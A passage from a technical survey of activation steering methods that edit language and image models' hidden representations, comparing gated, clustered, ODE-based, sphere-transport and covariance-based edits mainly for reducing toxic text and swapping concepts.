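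The method starts with prompts that have two possible completions, one with the concept and one without. For giraffes, one prompt describes looking out of a window at something elegant and tall, and the completions are "striding giraffe" and "soaring cloud". The method uses these to calculate how the model's weights would have to change to make completions with the concept more likely. An example's influence score estimates how far training on that example would push the weights in this direction. The calculation discounts changes that would also disturb the model's other predictions.

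Dixon and colleagues give each example a separate score for each layer, then convert these scores into positive weights that add up to 1. A setting called the temperature controls how unequal the weights are.

The fitting then works as before, except that examples can have unequal weights. Suppose A = (0, 1, 2) and B = (4, 6, 11) again, but the value 11 now has two thirds of the target weight and the other two have a sixth each. Half the weight of the source value 0 goes to 4 and half to 6, while all the weight of 1 and 2 goes to 11. The target mean rises from 7 to 9, and the least-squares line changes from 3.5a + 3.5 to 3a + 6. To suppress toxicity, Dixon and colleagues weight the source examples instead, so that the map fits the most characteristic toxic comments best.

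They fitted the maps to 2,000 toxic and 2,000 non-toxic comments from Jigsaw. The table gives the RoBERTa classifier's toxicity figures for TET prompts, with every edit at strength 1.

| Edit | Gemma-2-2B: toxic | Gemma-2-2B: perplexity | Gemma-2-2B: MMLU | Llama-3.2-3B: toxic | Llama-3.2-3B: perplexity | Llama-3.2-3B: MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.3% | 32.3 | 55.0% | 23.2% | 24.2 | 56.2% |
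| AcT | 4.8% | 32.4 | 52.4% | 16.6% | 26.1 | 51.7% |
| AcT, weighted | 1.8% | 51.6 | 43.8% | 15.9% | 34.7 | 27.6% |
| LinEAS | 3.6% | 32.4 | 52.0% | 12.0% | 25.5 | 55.4% |
| LinEAS, weighted | 3.3% | 34.6 | 52.0% | 11.2% | 25.1 | 55.4% |

Weighting makes AcT more effective on Gemma-2-2B but damages the model badly. On Llama-3.2-3B, it barely reduces toxicity further and lowers MMLU accuracy almost to chance. Weighting does much less damage with LinEAS, but it reduces toxicity by less than one additional percentage point on either model. The reduction is larger in the Jigsaw evaluation, where weighting lowered the share of continuations that a language model judged toxic from 9.5% to 1.8% on Gemma-2-2B and from 10.1% to 5.2% on Llama-3.2-3B.

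All the edits ran at strength 1, so the weighted maps may have lowered toxicity more partly because they moved the vectors further. Dixon and colleagues leave a comparison at equal perplexity to future work. The same problem affects their concept test on Gemma-2-2B, where weighting raised AcT's success rate from 71% to 72% and its perplexity on Wikipedia from 91 to 1,010.

### Gates that open by degrees

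A better gate has improved results more consistently than a better map. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, add one to existing edits. At each layer, they train a logistic regression to estimate the probability g that a vector belongs to the source class, and then apply that fraction of the edit T:

(1 − g)h + gT(h)

A vector with g = 0.02 hardly moves, one with g = 0.5 moves halfway, and one with g = 0.98 moves almost the whole way. This removes the jump that the nearest-mean rule creates at the boundary.

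Training the gate requires a control set of text that the edit should leave alone. For toxicity, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues use 32 toxic sentences, 32 non-toxic ones as the target and another 32 non-toxic ones as the control. In a space of thousands of dimensions, a linear classifier can separate so few examples perfectly, even by meaningless differences, so they project the vectors onto the five directions of greatest variance before training the gate. They train it on sentence averages, because nobody knows which tokens make a sentence toxic, but apply it to single tokens. The GPT-2 experiment has a similar mismatch, but here it affects only whether the edit is applied.

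To make the comparison fair, they set each edit to the strength that gave the lowest toxicity on TET without raising perplexity on Wikipedia by more than 5% or reducing MMLU accuracy by more than 3%. Each cell below gives toxicity without the gate, then with it.

| Edit | Qwen-2.5-1.5B | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.5% | 18.5% | 29.4% |
| Mean shift (CAA) | 13.7% → 8.6% | 4.5% → 3.5% | 14.2% → 9.8% |
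| ITI | 16.5% → 11.8% | 7.0% → 3.2% | 18.8% → 13.8% |
| LinEAS | 9.8% → 4.0% | 6.5% → 2.3% | 15.6% → 12.8% |

The gate reduces toxicity in all nine cases. Because it leaves encyclopedia articles and exam questions mostly alone, the edit can be stronger before the damage reaches the limit. The mean shift with the gate does better than LinEAS without the gate on all three models, and on Qwen-2.5-7B it also does better than LinEAS with the gate.

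Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues steered a model away from bananas and towards sentences that refuse a request, so that they could show the effect on individual texts without printing offensive ones. When they gave it the beginning of a fairy tale about an old man with two sons, the model continued with remarks about programming under the ungated mean shift at strength 1, but with the gate it continued the story even at strength 2. On a prompt about a monkey that eats bananas, the gated edit kept bananas out of the continuation, but the model wrote that the monkey lived in a text file.

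## What if a class does not form a single cloud?

An affine edit applies one rule to the whole source class. Suppose that insults, threats and obscenities form three equally large clumps at 0, 4 and 8 along some direction, and that non-toxic comments form clumps at 1, 3 and 11. The smallest edit that turns the first class into the second moves insults by 1, threats by −1 and obscenities by 3. No affine edit can do this, because affine edits keep evenly spaced points evenly spaced. The mean shift adds 1 to everything, which moves the threats in the wrong direction, to 5, where there is no non-toxic text. MiMiC's map also moves the threats to 5, and it puts the insults at −0.29 and the obscenities at 10.29.

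Several newer edits therefore let the displacement depend on where a vector lies. The most direct, CHaRS (concept heterogeneity-aware representation steering), divides each class into clusters and moves each vector according to which clusters it is near.

### From one Gaussian to a mixture

In the theory behind CHaRS, Abdullaev and colleagues model each class as a mixture of Gaussians, with one Gaussian per cluster. There is no general formula for the optimal transport between two mixtures, so they use Delon and Desolneux's restricted version from 2020, which allows only couplings that are themselves Gaussian mixtures. A small coupling table then pairs source clusters with target clusters, and the Gaussian formula from the MiMiC derivation applies within each pair. The restriction can raise the transport cost but never lower it.

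The coupling may split a source cluster between several target clusters, but an edit has to return a single vector. CHaRS takes the average of the possible destinations, known as the barycentric projection:

T(h) = Σₖ Σₗ P(k | h) · (γₖₗ / pₖ) · Tₖₗ(h)

Here P(k | h) is the probability that h came from source cluster k, pₖ is that cluster's share of the source class, γₖₗ is the mass the coupling moves from source cluster k to target cluster l, and Tₖₗ is the Gaussian map from cluster k to cluster l.

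### The method in practice

The version that runs in a language model is simpler. A source class might have cluster centres at 0 and 4, holding 75% and 25% of its examples, and a target class might have centres at 10 and 14, each holding half of its examples.

1. **Clustering.** The k-means algorithm divides each class into K clusters. It assigns every example to the nearest centre, moves each centre (or centroid) to the mean of its examples, and repeats.
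2. **Pairing.** CHaRS looks for a coupling between the centroids that makes the following sum small, where Cᵢⱼ is the squared distance between source centroid i and target centroid j:

   Σ PᵢⱼCᵢⱼ + ε Σ Pᵢⱼ log Pᵢⱼ

The first term of this entropic optimal transport objective is the ordinary transport cost. The second is smallest when the mass is spread widely, so a larger ε gives a more blurred plan.
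3. **Displacement.** Each source cluster gets one displacement, from its centroid to the mass-weighted average of the target centroids it is paired with.
4. **Mixing.** A new vector moves by a weighted average of these displacements, with more weight on large clusters and clusters whose centroids are near the vector.

Without the entropy term, the optimal plan sends 0.5 of the mass from 0 to 10, 0.25 from 0 to 14 and 0.25 from 4 to 14. The cluster at 0 moves by 11.33, the distance to its average destination of (0.5 × 10 + 0.25 × 14)/0.75 = 11.33. The cluster at 4 moves by 10.

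Sinkhorn's algorithm solves the problem with the entropy term. It starts from a table with entries exp(−Cᵢⱼ/ε), multiplies each row by whatever number gives it the right total, does the same for each column, and repeats, because fixing the columns upsets the rows a little. The released code sets ε to the median of the costs by default. The costs here are 100, 196, 36 and 100, so ε is 100. After one round the rows add up to 0.737 and 0.263 instead of 0.75 and 0.25, and after more rounds the table settles at:

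| | To 10 | To 14 |
|---|---|---|
| From 0 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| From 4 | 0.11 | 0.14 |

This is close to splitting every cluster evenly between the two targets. The displacements are now 11.92 and 8.24.

For the mixing step, the code gives cluster i a weight proportional to

pᵢ exp(−‖h − aᵢ‖² / (σm))

where aᵢ is the centroid, m is the median squared distance from h to the centroids, and the bandwidth σ is 1 by default. (The paper scales the distances slightly differently.) Suppose a vector's squared distances to the two source centroids are 100 and 110, mostly because of differences in other dimensions. Taking m as 100, the lower of the two, gives weights of 0.77 and 0.23, so the vector moves by 11.07.

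CHaRS drops much of the mixture theory. It moves every cluster without stretching it, as if paired clusters had the same covariance, so with a single cluster it is the mean shift and not MiMiC. It also replaces the probability that h came from a cluster with a weight based on distance. Using a blurred plan instead of the optimal one brings back part of the original problem, because the cluster at 0 ends up centred on 11.92, between the two target clusters.

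### What CHaRS achieved

Abdullaev and colleagues compared CHaRS with the linear version of AcT, which fits a separate line for each neuron. They fitted both edits in layer order and repeated AcT's toxicity test, using the same number of openings from RealToxicityPrompts and the same two judges, a RoBERTa classifier and a language model.

| Model | Edit | Toxic (classifier) | Toxic (language model) | Perplexity on Wikipedia | MMLU |
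|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | None | 2.93% | 10.77% | 14.40 | 53.0% |
| | AcT, linear | 0.67% | 4.60% | 14.62 | 51.8% |
| | CHaRS | 0.53% | 3.63% | 15.06 | 50.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | None | 4.80% | 14.60% | 9.17 | 65.5% |
| | AcT, linear | 1.93% | 7.73% | 9.32 | 64.6% |
| | CHaRS | 1.23% | 4.80% | 9.85 | 64.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | None | 3.43% | 10.27% | 10.13 | 74.3% |
| | AcT, linear | 1.80% | 6.10% | 10.36 | 73.7% |
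| | CHaRS | 1.03% | 4.97% | 10.61 | 73.4% |

CHaRS leaves less toxicity than AcT on every model. On Gemma-2-2B the classifier flags about one fewer continuation in 1,000, and the spreads between runs overlap. On Qwen-2.5-7B toxicity is 43% lower. A variant that keeps only the main directions in which the displacements differ gave similar figures. CHaRS also has higher perplexity and lower MMLU accuracy than AcT on all three models, so it may reduce toxicity more simply because it makes larger edits. Abdullaev and colleagues nonetheless conclude that general ability doesn't suffer relative to AcT.

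Another test used two visual styles on FLUX.1, an image generator, with the edits fitted to 512 captions with and without style descriptions. For the cyberpunk style, CHaRS reached its highest score from an automatic style classifier at a strength of 0.8, while AcT needed a higher strength and lost more of the caption's content. The content still changed in one example, where the horses in a street scene became cars at higher strengths.

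Forty-four people then compared pairs of images. They preferred CHaRS for style in 54% of choices for cyberpunk and 79% for sketches, and for faithfulness to the caption in 60% and 63%. The advantage in cyberpunk style is small, given its reported standard deviation of 3.4 points. The CHaRS images were also slightly closer to a reference picture in the same style, as measured by LPIPS, which scores how different two images look (0.67 against 0.70 for cyberpunk and 0.69 against 0.74 for sketches).

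The toxicity experiment does not compare CHaRS with the mean shift, which is CHaRS with K = 1. That comparison matters because the mean-only version of AcT had already performed as well as the linear version on Gemma-2-2B. Makarov made the comparison in October 2026, starting with some short algebra.

### Why the displacements average to the mean shift

Let pᵢ and qⱼ be the shares of the source and target examples in each cluster, and aᵢ and bⱼ the centroids. In any coupling, row i adds up to pᵢ and column j to qⱼ. The displacement of source cluster i is

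Dᵢ = (1/pᵢ) Σⱼ Pᵢⱼbⱼ − aᵢ

Multiplying by pᵢ cancels the fraction. Adding up over the source clusters then gives

Σᵢ pᵢDᵢ = Σⱼ (Σᵢ Pᵢⱼ) bⱼ − Σᵢ pᵢaᵢ = Σⱼ qⱼbⱼ − Σᵢ pᵢaᵢ = μₜ − μₛ

The second step uses the column totals. The third holds because the average of the cluster means, weighted by cluster size, is the mean of the whole class. So the displacements average to the mean shift δ for any coupling.

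In the example, the source mean is 0.75 × 0 + 0.25 × 4 = 1 and the target mean is 12, so δ = 11. The average displacement is also 11 under the optimal transport plan (0.75 × 11.33 + 0.25 × 10), under Sinkhorn's plan (0.75 × 11.92 + 0.25 × 8.24), and under a plan that ignores distance and sends each source cluster evenly to both targets (0.75 × 12 + 0.25 × 8).

The coupling therefore only decides how to divide a fixed total among the clusters. If wᵢ(h) are the mixing weights for a vector h, its displacement differs from the mean shift by

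Σᵢ (wᵢ(h) − pᵢ) Dᵢ

A clustered edit can differ from an unclustered one only for vectors whose mixing weights differ from the cluster sizes. In the example, the weights (0.77 and 0.23) were close to the sizes (0.75 and 0.25), so the vector moved by 11.07, hardly more than 11.

### The default settings reproduce the mean shift

In real models, the weights are just as close to the cluster sizes. The CHaRS code for toxicity uses four clusters of sentence averages but applies the edit to single tokens. Sentence averages lie close together, and any single token lies far from all of them, at similar distances. Makarov measured this in Gemma-2-2B and IBM's Granite-3.1-2B. For a typical token, the distance factor for the nearest cluster was only 1.11 to 1.29 times that for the farthest. The average displacement differed from the mean shift by 0.7 to 2.7% of its length.

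The edits also had nearly the same effect on the text. Makarov ran the CHaRS code at every layer and compared it with the mean-only version of AcT on toxicity and perplexity, using two models and two strengths. In all eight comparisons, an equivalence test ruled out any difference larger than a limit chosen beforehand, which was 10% for toxicity and 2% for perplexity. The toxicity interval closest to its limit ran from −0.1% to +6.3%. When Makarov edited only one layer at a strength of 2, CHaRS and the mean shift produced identical continuations for about half of the prompts.

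These tests don't cover Llama-3-8B or Qwen-2.5-7B, where Abdullaev and colleagues reported their largest gains over AcT. Makarov also found no advantage over linear AcT, but did not test for equivalence. Unlike Abdullaev and colleagues, Makarov had the model always choose the most likely next token instead of drawing one at random, and built the maps from fewer comments.

### A sharper map

Makarov used the algebra to choose which settings to change so that a clustered edit could differ from the mean shift. The new map has 32 clusters of individual tokens instead of four clusters of sentence averages. The weight on entropy is a hundredth of the median cost, so each source cluster maps mainly to one or two target clusters. The bandwidth is 0.1 instead of 1. Among the nearer half of the clusters, this raises the maximum ratio between two clusters' distance factors from e (about 2.7) to e¹⁰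 (about 22,000).

Makarov fitted this map and the mean shift to 2,000 toxic and 2,000 non-toxic comments from Jigsaw, applied them at one layer in the middle of each model, and had the models continue 3,000 toxic openings. At a strength of 3, which moves vectors three times the fitted displacement, the mean shift removed 85% of the toxicity on Gemma and 76% on Granite. The sharper map left 37 to 39% less toxicity than the mean shift on Gemma and 51 to 61% less on Granite, depending on the random start of the clustering. The main classifier scored 50 of Gemma's continuations as more likely toxic than not with the mean shift and 26 with the sharper map. On Granite, the counts were 128 and 30. At a strength of 1, the two methods did not differ significantly.

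The main classifier, toxic-bert, was trained on Jigsaw comments, and the edits were also derived from Jigsaw comments. An edit could therefore lower this classifier's toxicity score without making the text less offensive to readers. Makarov also scored the text with two other classifiers, one trained on offensive tweets and one on ToxiGen, a dataset of mostly implicit hate speech. The table shows how much the average toxicity score changed relative to the mean shift.

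| Classifier | Gemma-2-2B, strength 2 | Gemma-2-2B, strength 3 | Granite-3.1-2B, strength 2 | Granite-3.1-2B, strength 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| toxic-bert | −16% | −39% | −29% | −61% |
| Offensive tweets | −3% | −9% | −7% | −18% |
| ToxiGen | −12% | −21% | −28% | −56% |

On Granite, every reduction is significant after correcting for the number of tests. On Gemma, the tweet classifier's scores confirm the advantage only at strength 3, and the ToxiGen classifier's scores don't confirm it at either strength. The advantage also disappeared at strength 3 when Makarov edited an earlier layer of Gemma.

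At equal strength, the sharper map makes the text somewhat less natural. On Granite at strength 3, its perplexity is 17% higher than the mean shift's. But the mean shift would need a strength of about 3.7 on Gemma and 4.4 on Granite to remove as much toxicity, and at those strengths the sharper map has the lower perplexity, by 7% on Gemma and 12.5% on Granite. This advantage also depends on the judge, and shrinks to 5% and 6% when a commercial model decides which strengths count as equally toxic. At strength 3, all of these edits raise perplexity on harmless openings by 23 to 37%.

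Compressing the models hardly changed the result. Engineers often store a model's weights in eight or four bits each to save memory, which slightly changes the hidden representations. In both formats, the sharper map still left 29 to 46% less toxicity than the mean shift on Gemma and 56 to 60% less on Granite. Maps fitted to the full model worked about as well on the four-bit model as those fitted directly to it.

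### Do the clusters explain the gain?

Makarov also tested a map that uses the same 32 clusters and the same sharp coupling but moves every token by nearly the same vector. Its bandwidth is 10, so distance has almost no effect, and it ignores cluster size, so this vector is close to the unweighted average of the displacements. In the two-cluster example, that average would be (11.33 + 10)/2 = 10.67 instead of 11. At strength 3, this map left 30% less toxicity than the mean shift on Gemma and 29% less on Granite. On Gemma, its reduction as measured by the ToxiGen classifier was slightly larger than the sharper map's, 25% against 21%.

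Much of the improvement may therefore come from finding a better single direction. The largest clusters consist mostly of function words and other common words, while those with the longest displacements contain profanity and slurs. An average that ignores cluster size could find a better direction because it gives the small, profane clusters more weight than the mean shift does. On Granite, the sharper map removed more toxicity than the nearly constant one, and the difference was 32% of the toxicity left after the mean shift. On Gemma, the difference in toxicity wasn't clear. The two maps differ in bandwidth and in how they treat cluster size, so the comparison can't isolate the value of moving tokens differently.

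The contents of the clusters also weaken the original argument for having them. The clusters grouped tokens largely by their role in the sentence, with no sign of separate regions for insults and threats. Abdullaev and colleagues found distinct regions in harmful instructions, where the last token's vector groups requests by kind, such as malware or fraud. Nobody has shown that toxic comments divide in the same way.

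The coupling does matter once the bandwidth is small. Makarov ran the sharper map with ε set back to the median cost, and at strength 3 the text collapsed into repeated fragments. A blurred plan sends every cluster towards nearly the same point, so tokens with different meanings may all be losing what distinguishes them. Neither toxicity scores nor perplexity revealed this failure. On Gemma, perplexity fell from 7.0 at strength 2 to 6.5 at strength 3, because a loop of short words is easy to predict. The share of distinct four-word sequences in a continuation dropped to 53%, compared with about 90% for the mean shift.

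No one has tested whether transport itself is needed. Pairing each toxic cluster with the nearest non-toxic one might work as well, and so might using a single vector equal to the sharper map's average displacement. Makarov also chose the settings partly from trial runs on the same openings used for the final tests, so the gain may be somewhat overstated.

### Following a path instead of taking one step

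CHaRS picks a displacement for each vector and applies it in one step. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *ODESTEER*, divide the edit into many small steps and recompute the direction after each one. Their method first learns a function r(h), the logarithm of how much more probable the vector h is in the target class than in the source class. It does this with logistic regression, but on random combinations of products of the vector's entries instead of the entries themselves. The edit then follows the direction in which r rises fastest:

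dh/dt = ∇r(h) / ‖∇r(h)‖

An equation like this, which gives the direction of movement at every point, is an ordinary differential equation (the "ODE" in the name). A computer solves it approximately by taking short steps up to a time T.

The mean shift is a special case of following the gradient of r, the log ratio of the target density to the source density. If both classes are Gaussian with identity covariance, this gradient is μₜ − μₛ everywhere, so the path is straight and one long step is enough. The gradient of a linear probe is also constant and equals its weight vector. Only a nonlinear r can move different vectors in different directions. Suppose the source class follows N(0, 1) and the target class is an equal mix of N(−3, 1) and N(3, 1). The two means are equal, so the mean shift does nothing. But r(x) = log cosh(3x) − 4.5 has slope 3 tanh(3x), which moves a value of 0.5 right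 and a value of −0.5 left, each towards the nearer clump.

This procedure minimises only the classifier's prediction error. Unlike optimal transport, it doesn't minimise the distance moved and is not designed to reproduce the target distribution. Because the speed is always 1, every vector travels a path of length T, however toxic it was initially. In the example, T = 2.5 moves the point at 0.5 to 3, the centre of the right-hand clump. T = 5 moves it to 5.5, because r keeps rising beyond the clump.

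Zhao and colleagues edited one layer of several models and compared the toxicity scores with those of affine edits. On Llama-3.1-8B, their edit lowered the score from 0.226 to 0.116, compared with 0.195 for MiMiC and 0.201 for linear AcT. Perplexity was 20.95, about two points higher than with either. Most of the gain came from the learned direction rather than the curved path. A single step with the same function r gave a score of 0.123. Across the three models in this test, one step gave between 84 and 96% of the full reduction.

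### A bridge between the classes

*Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (July 2026) also uses transport. In the four models tested, vectors at the same layer have nearly the same length, with a standard deviation of 2.5 to 7.3% of the mean, so the paper's method, COBRAS, treats them as points on a sphere and changes only their direction.

The theory starts from Brownian motion, in which particles wander across this sphere without any preferred direction. The Schrödinger bridge is the random process that departs least from Brownian motion while starting out distributed like the source class and finishing distributed like the target class. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures this departure, and it is zero only when two probability distributions are identical.

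In practice COBRAS only needs to decide how to pair the starting points with the end points. It minimises

Σ Pᵢⱼ log(Pᵢⱼ / Qᵢⱼ), with Qᵢⱼ proportional to exp(−dᵢⱼ² / 2ε)

where dᵢⱼ is the distance along the sphere between source example i and target example j. Expanding the logarithm gives

(1/2ε) Σ Pᵢⱼdᵢⱼ² + Σ Pᵢⱼ log Pᵢⱼ + a constant

This is again the entropic transport problem, which Sinkhorn's algorithm solves. Unlike CHaRS, COBRAS pairs individual examples instead of cluster centres.

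To edit a new vector, COBRAS averages the directions towards target examples and subtracts the average direction towards source examples. Nearby examples count for more, and so do those that the plan connects to other nearby examples. It then takes a short step along the sphere and repeats. The steps are smaller if the vector already points towards the target class. A gate also shrinks them to nothing if the prompt looks unlike any of the examples used for fitting, whether or not the prompt is toxic.

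The table gives toxicity scores for continuations of RealToxicityPrompts in both studies.

| Edit | Llama-3.1-8B, Zhao and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, COBRAS study | Qwen-2.5-7B, Zhao and colleagues | Qwen-2.5-7B, COBRAS study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.226 | 0.218 | 0.194 | 0.194 |
| Mean shift (CAA) | 0.203 | 0.152 | 0.185 | 0.119 |
| MiMiC | 0.195 | 0.198 | 0.176 | 0.176 |
| AcT, linear | 0.201 | 0.199 | 0.180 | 0.181 |
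| ODESteer | 0.116 | 0.124 | 0.121 | 0.170 |
| COBRAS | – | 0.107 | – | 0.114 |

COBRAS has the lowest score on both models and roughly halves the toxicity that MiMiC leaves on Llama-3.1-8B, with perplexity rising from 18.7 to 20.1. But results for the same edit vary widely between studies. On Qwen-2.5-7B, ODESteer scored 0.121 in its own paper and 0.170 in the later study, while the mean shift scored 0.185 in the first and 0.119 in the second, almost level with COBRAS. The mean shift had higher perplexity than COBRAS on Qwen-2.5-7B (28.2 against 23.8) but slightly lower perplexity on Llama-3.1-8B. Differences in strength and other settings could explain much of the apparent advantage of a curved edit over a straight one.

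The gate has clearer benefits. When edits were fitted to make answers more truthful, COBRAS kept accuracy on MMLU and school mathematics problems close to the unedited model's, while several other edits lowered it substantially. A simpler gate, based on the distance to the nearest source examples, had the same effect when applied to the mean shift and ODESteer on Llama-3.1-8B, but it lowered their TruthfulQA scores by 1.8 to 4.5 points.

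COBRAS also takes more computation, since it compares each vector with the stored examples at every step. Generating text took 32% longer than without the edit. Keeping a quarter of the examples and taking only two steps reduced the slowdown to 7% but lowered the TruthfulQA score by 1.8 points.

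## How can an edit change one concept and leave the others alone?

An edit that reproduces the target class also copies incidental differences between the classes, such as topic. A constant shift also changes inputs that should stay the same. Suppose an engineer wants an image generator to draw motorcycles whenever a user asks for horses. Adding the difference between the motorcycle mean and the horse mean to every vector turns horses into motorcycles, but it also moves the vectors for cows, judges and motorcycles by the same amount.

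A trained gate, such as the one from Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues, can limit the shift to the vectors that should change. Gaintseva and colleagues instead make the shift depend on how much of the source concept a vector contains.

### Covariance with a label

Give every item in a broad sample of data a label z, which is 1 if the item contains a concept and 0 if it doesn't. The cross-covariance σ is the vector of covariances between z and each entry of the hidden representation. It equals

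σ = p(μ_c − μ)

where p is the share of items with the concept, μ_c is their mean and μ is the mean of the whole sample. So σ points from the overall mean towards the concept's mean. If horses make up 10% of the sample and their mean lies 5 units from the overall mean, σ has length 0.5.

An affine edit Ah + b turns σ into Aσ, whatever b is, so a requirement about a concept becomes an equation for A. LEACE, for example, is the affine edit with the smallest average squared change that satisfies Aσ = 0. Gaintseva and colleagues also aim for a small average squared change, but they require Aσ to equal something other than zero.

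### Reversing the sign

The first edit, LEACE-Switch, requires Aσ = −σ, so the representation depends on the label as strongly as before but in the opposite direction. The smallest affine edit that achieves this takes LEACE's step twice. The first step removes the concept's component, and the second moves the vector equally far to the other side. On standardized data, this is the reflection h − 2⟨h, s⟩s, which engineers were already using.

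LEACE-Switch assumes that every item belongs either to the concept or to its opposite, as in a dataset of only horses and motorcycles. It also swaps the two, so a request for a motorcycle produces a horse.

### Replacing one concept with another

MidSteer gives the source and target concepts separate labels, with cross-covariances σ₁ and σ₂, and requires

Aσ₁ = σ₂

After the edit, the source label has the cross-covariance that the target label had before it. Items with neither concept affect the edit only through the average squared change, which the edit keeps as small as possible.

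The solution is simplest for whitened data, with mean zero and identity covariance. Write A = I + D, so that D produces the displacement. The average squared change is then the sum of the squares of D's entries, and the requirement becomes Dσ₁ = σ₂ − σ₁. That puts one linear condition on each row of D, as in the derivation of LEACE, and the shortest row that meets it is a multiple of σ₁. Stacking the rows gives

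f(h) = h + (σ₂ − σ₁)(σ₁·h)/‖σ₁‖²

The product σ₁·h is a least-squares prediction of the source label, measured from the label's average. How MidSteer moves a vector therefore depends on how strongly the vector resembles the source concept. A vector that strongly resembles a horse moves far towards motorcycles, one at right angles to σ₁ does not move, and one that resembles a horse less than average moves slightly the other way. Setting σ₂ to zero gives LEACE, and setting it to −σ₁ gives LEACE-Switch.

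Suppose the two concepts are σ₁ = (1, 0) and σ₂ = (0, 1). MidSteer turns (h₁, h₂) into (0, h₁ + h₂), while a reflection along the difference between the concepts swaps the two coordinates. The table compares these edits with a constant shift of (−1, 1). The cow in the table looks a little like a horse. All three edits leave any other dimensions unchanged.

| Vector | Constant shift | Reflection | MidSteer |
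|---|---|---|---|
| Horse (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Motorcycle (0, 1) | (−1, 2) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Cow (0.3, 0) | (−0.7, 1) | (0, 0.3) | (0, 0.3) |
| Legislator (0, 0) | (−1, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

Only MidSteer leaves the motorcycle unchanged, but its matrix is singular, meaning that different inputs can give the same output. The vectors (0.7, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.7) both become (0, 0.9), so the edit destroys anything the network had encoded in the difference between the two coordinates. The reflection loses no information, because applying it again restores the original vector.

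If σ₁ and σ₂ overlap, MidSteer no longer leaves the target unchanged. With σ₂ = (0.6, 0.8), the source still moves to (0.6, 0.8), but a target vector already there moves to (0.36, 1.28). The matrix is now invertible. If the overlap is negative, as with σ₂ = (−0.6, 0.8), the target vector moves to (0.36, 0.32) and loses about half its length. If σ₂ = −σ₁, the source and target swap positions.

The edit also depends on how frequent each concept is, because σ contains the factor p. MidSteer maps the source mean to p₂/p₁ times the target mean, with both measured from the overall mean. If the sample contains twice as many horses as motorcycles, MidSteer moves the average horse to a point half as far from the overall mean as the average motorcycle.

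### Horses into motorcycles

Gaintseva and colleagues estimated the covariance of all the vectors from 50,000 general prompts and the cross-covariances from 1,000 prompts about the concepts. Estimating the covariance took less than half an hour for a 14-billion-parameter language model, and the result can be reused for every concept. Each new pair of concepts takes about a minute. Because the edit is affine, they merged it into the model's weights.

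They tested three edits on the image generator SDXL, each at the strength its theory prescribes. MidSteer uses a strength of 1, and the other two use 2 because a strength of 1 would erase the concept. The plain reflection, without whitening, comes from *CASteer*, an earlier steering method for image generators. CLIP, a model that compares images with text, scored how well each picture matched a word.

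| Edit | Horse prompts: "horse" | Horse prompts: "motorcycle" | Motorcycle prompts: "horse" | Motorcycle prompts: "motorcycle" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.0 | 49.1 | 51.8 | 70.7 |
| Reflection | 52.1 | 69.5 | 68.3 | 52.9 |
| LEACE-Switch | 51.2 | 68.8 | 67.6 | 53.3 |
| MidSteer | 51.2 | 68.7 | 51.9 | 70.7 |

All three turn horses into motorcycles equally well. The reflection and LEACE-Switch also turn motorcycles into horses, and MidSteer doesn't, as the algebra predicts.

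For other subjects, the Fréchet inception distance (FID) measures how far the edited pictures differ from the unedited ones. FID is the squared Wasserstein distance between two Gaussians, the formula from the derivation of MiMiC, applied to features that an image classifier computes. On cow prompts it was 42.7 for the reflection, 25.2 for LEACE-Switch and 23.9 for MidSteer. Whitening therefore accounts for nearly all the improvement on cows, and MidSteer's own contribution is to preserve the pictures of motorcycles.

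At higher strengths, the edit turns cows into motorcycles. In the toy example, a strength of 3 triples the cow's displacement and moves the cow to (−0.6, 0.9), close to a real motorcycle. On SDXL at that strength, images generated from cow prompts scored 51.0 for "cow", down from 72.7, and 66.7 for "motorcycle". LEACE-Switch has the same problem. At twice the prescribed strength, the cow score was 65.9 with MidSteer, 64.6 with LEACE-Switch and 48.6 with the reflection.

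In language models, MidSteer had almost no effect at its prescribed strength of 1. When Llama-2-7B-chat answered prompts about horses with MidSteer at this strength, GPT-4o-mini rated the answers' relevance to motorcycles at 0.1 out of 10, the same as without an edit. At strength 2, the rating was 8.6, compared with 7.6 for the reflection and 6.0 for LEACE-Switch, for which 2 is the prescribed strength. The next table gives the ratings for the target concept at strength 3.

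| Prompts about | Target concept | No edit | Reflection | LEACE-Switch | MidSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horses | Motorcycle | 0.1 | 7.8 | 7.5 | 9.5 |
| Motorcycles | Motorcycle | 9.7 | 4.4 | 3.4 | 9.8 |
| Dogs | Cat | 0.2 | 5.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 |
| Cats | Cat | 9.7 | 1.7 | 2.3 | 9.7 |
| Chihuahuas | Muffin | 0.0 | 5.0 | 6.2 | 7.9 |
| Muffins | Muffin | 9.7 | 6.8 | 8.8 | 9.7 |

Here MidSteer also replaces the source concept more completely. In one sample from Qwen2.5-14B, a request for a story about a horse produced one about a community of motorcycles living beside a speedway. Under the plain reflection, a request for a story about a motorcycle produced one about an old stallion in a city.

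High-strength edits also damage related concepts in text. With the dog-to-cat edit at strength 5, the scores of answers to prompts about wolves fell from 9.5 to 6.3 for "wolf" and rose from 0.0 to 3.9 for "cat". With LEACE-Switch at the same strength, the scores were 9.2 and 0.1.

On Llama-2-7B, erasing a concept damaged other subjects more than replacing it did. LEACE needed a strength of 3 to remove horses from the answers, which also lowered the ratings from about 8.4 to 3.3 for cows and 4.6 for legislators. Replacing horses with motorcycles at strength 3 kept both ratings above 8. On Qwen2.5-7B, however, LEACE at strength 3 removed horses and barely affected the other subjects.

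### Toxicity into helpfulness

Gaintseva and colleagues also tried to replace toxicity with helpfulness in Llama-2-7B-chat. They gave the model fairly toxic openings from RealToxicityPrompts and scored its continuations with Detoxify, an automatic classifier. Without an edit, the continuations scored 0.371.

| Strength | Reflection | LEACE-Switch | MidSteer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.385 | 0.374 | 0.388 |
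| 2 | 0.368 | 0.371 | 0.343 |
| 3 | 0.369 | 0.344 | 0.309 |
| 4 | 0.393 | 0.339 | 0.330 |
| 5 | 0.380 | 0.346 | 0.281 |

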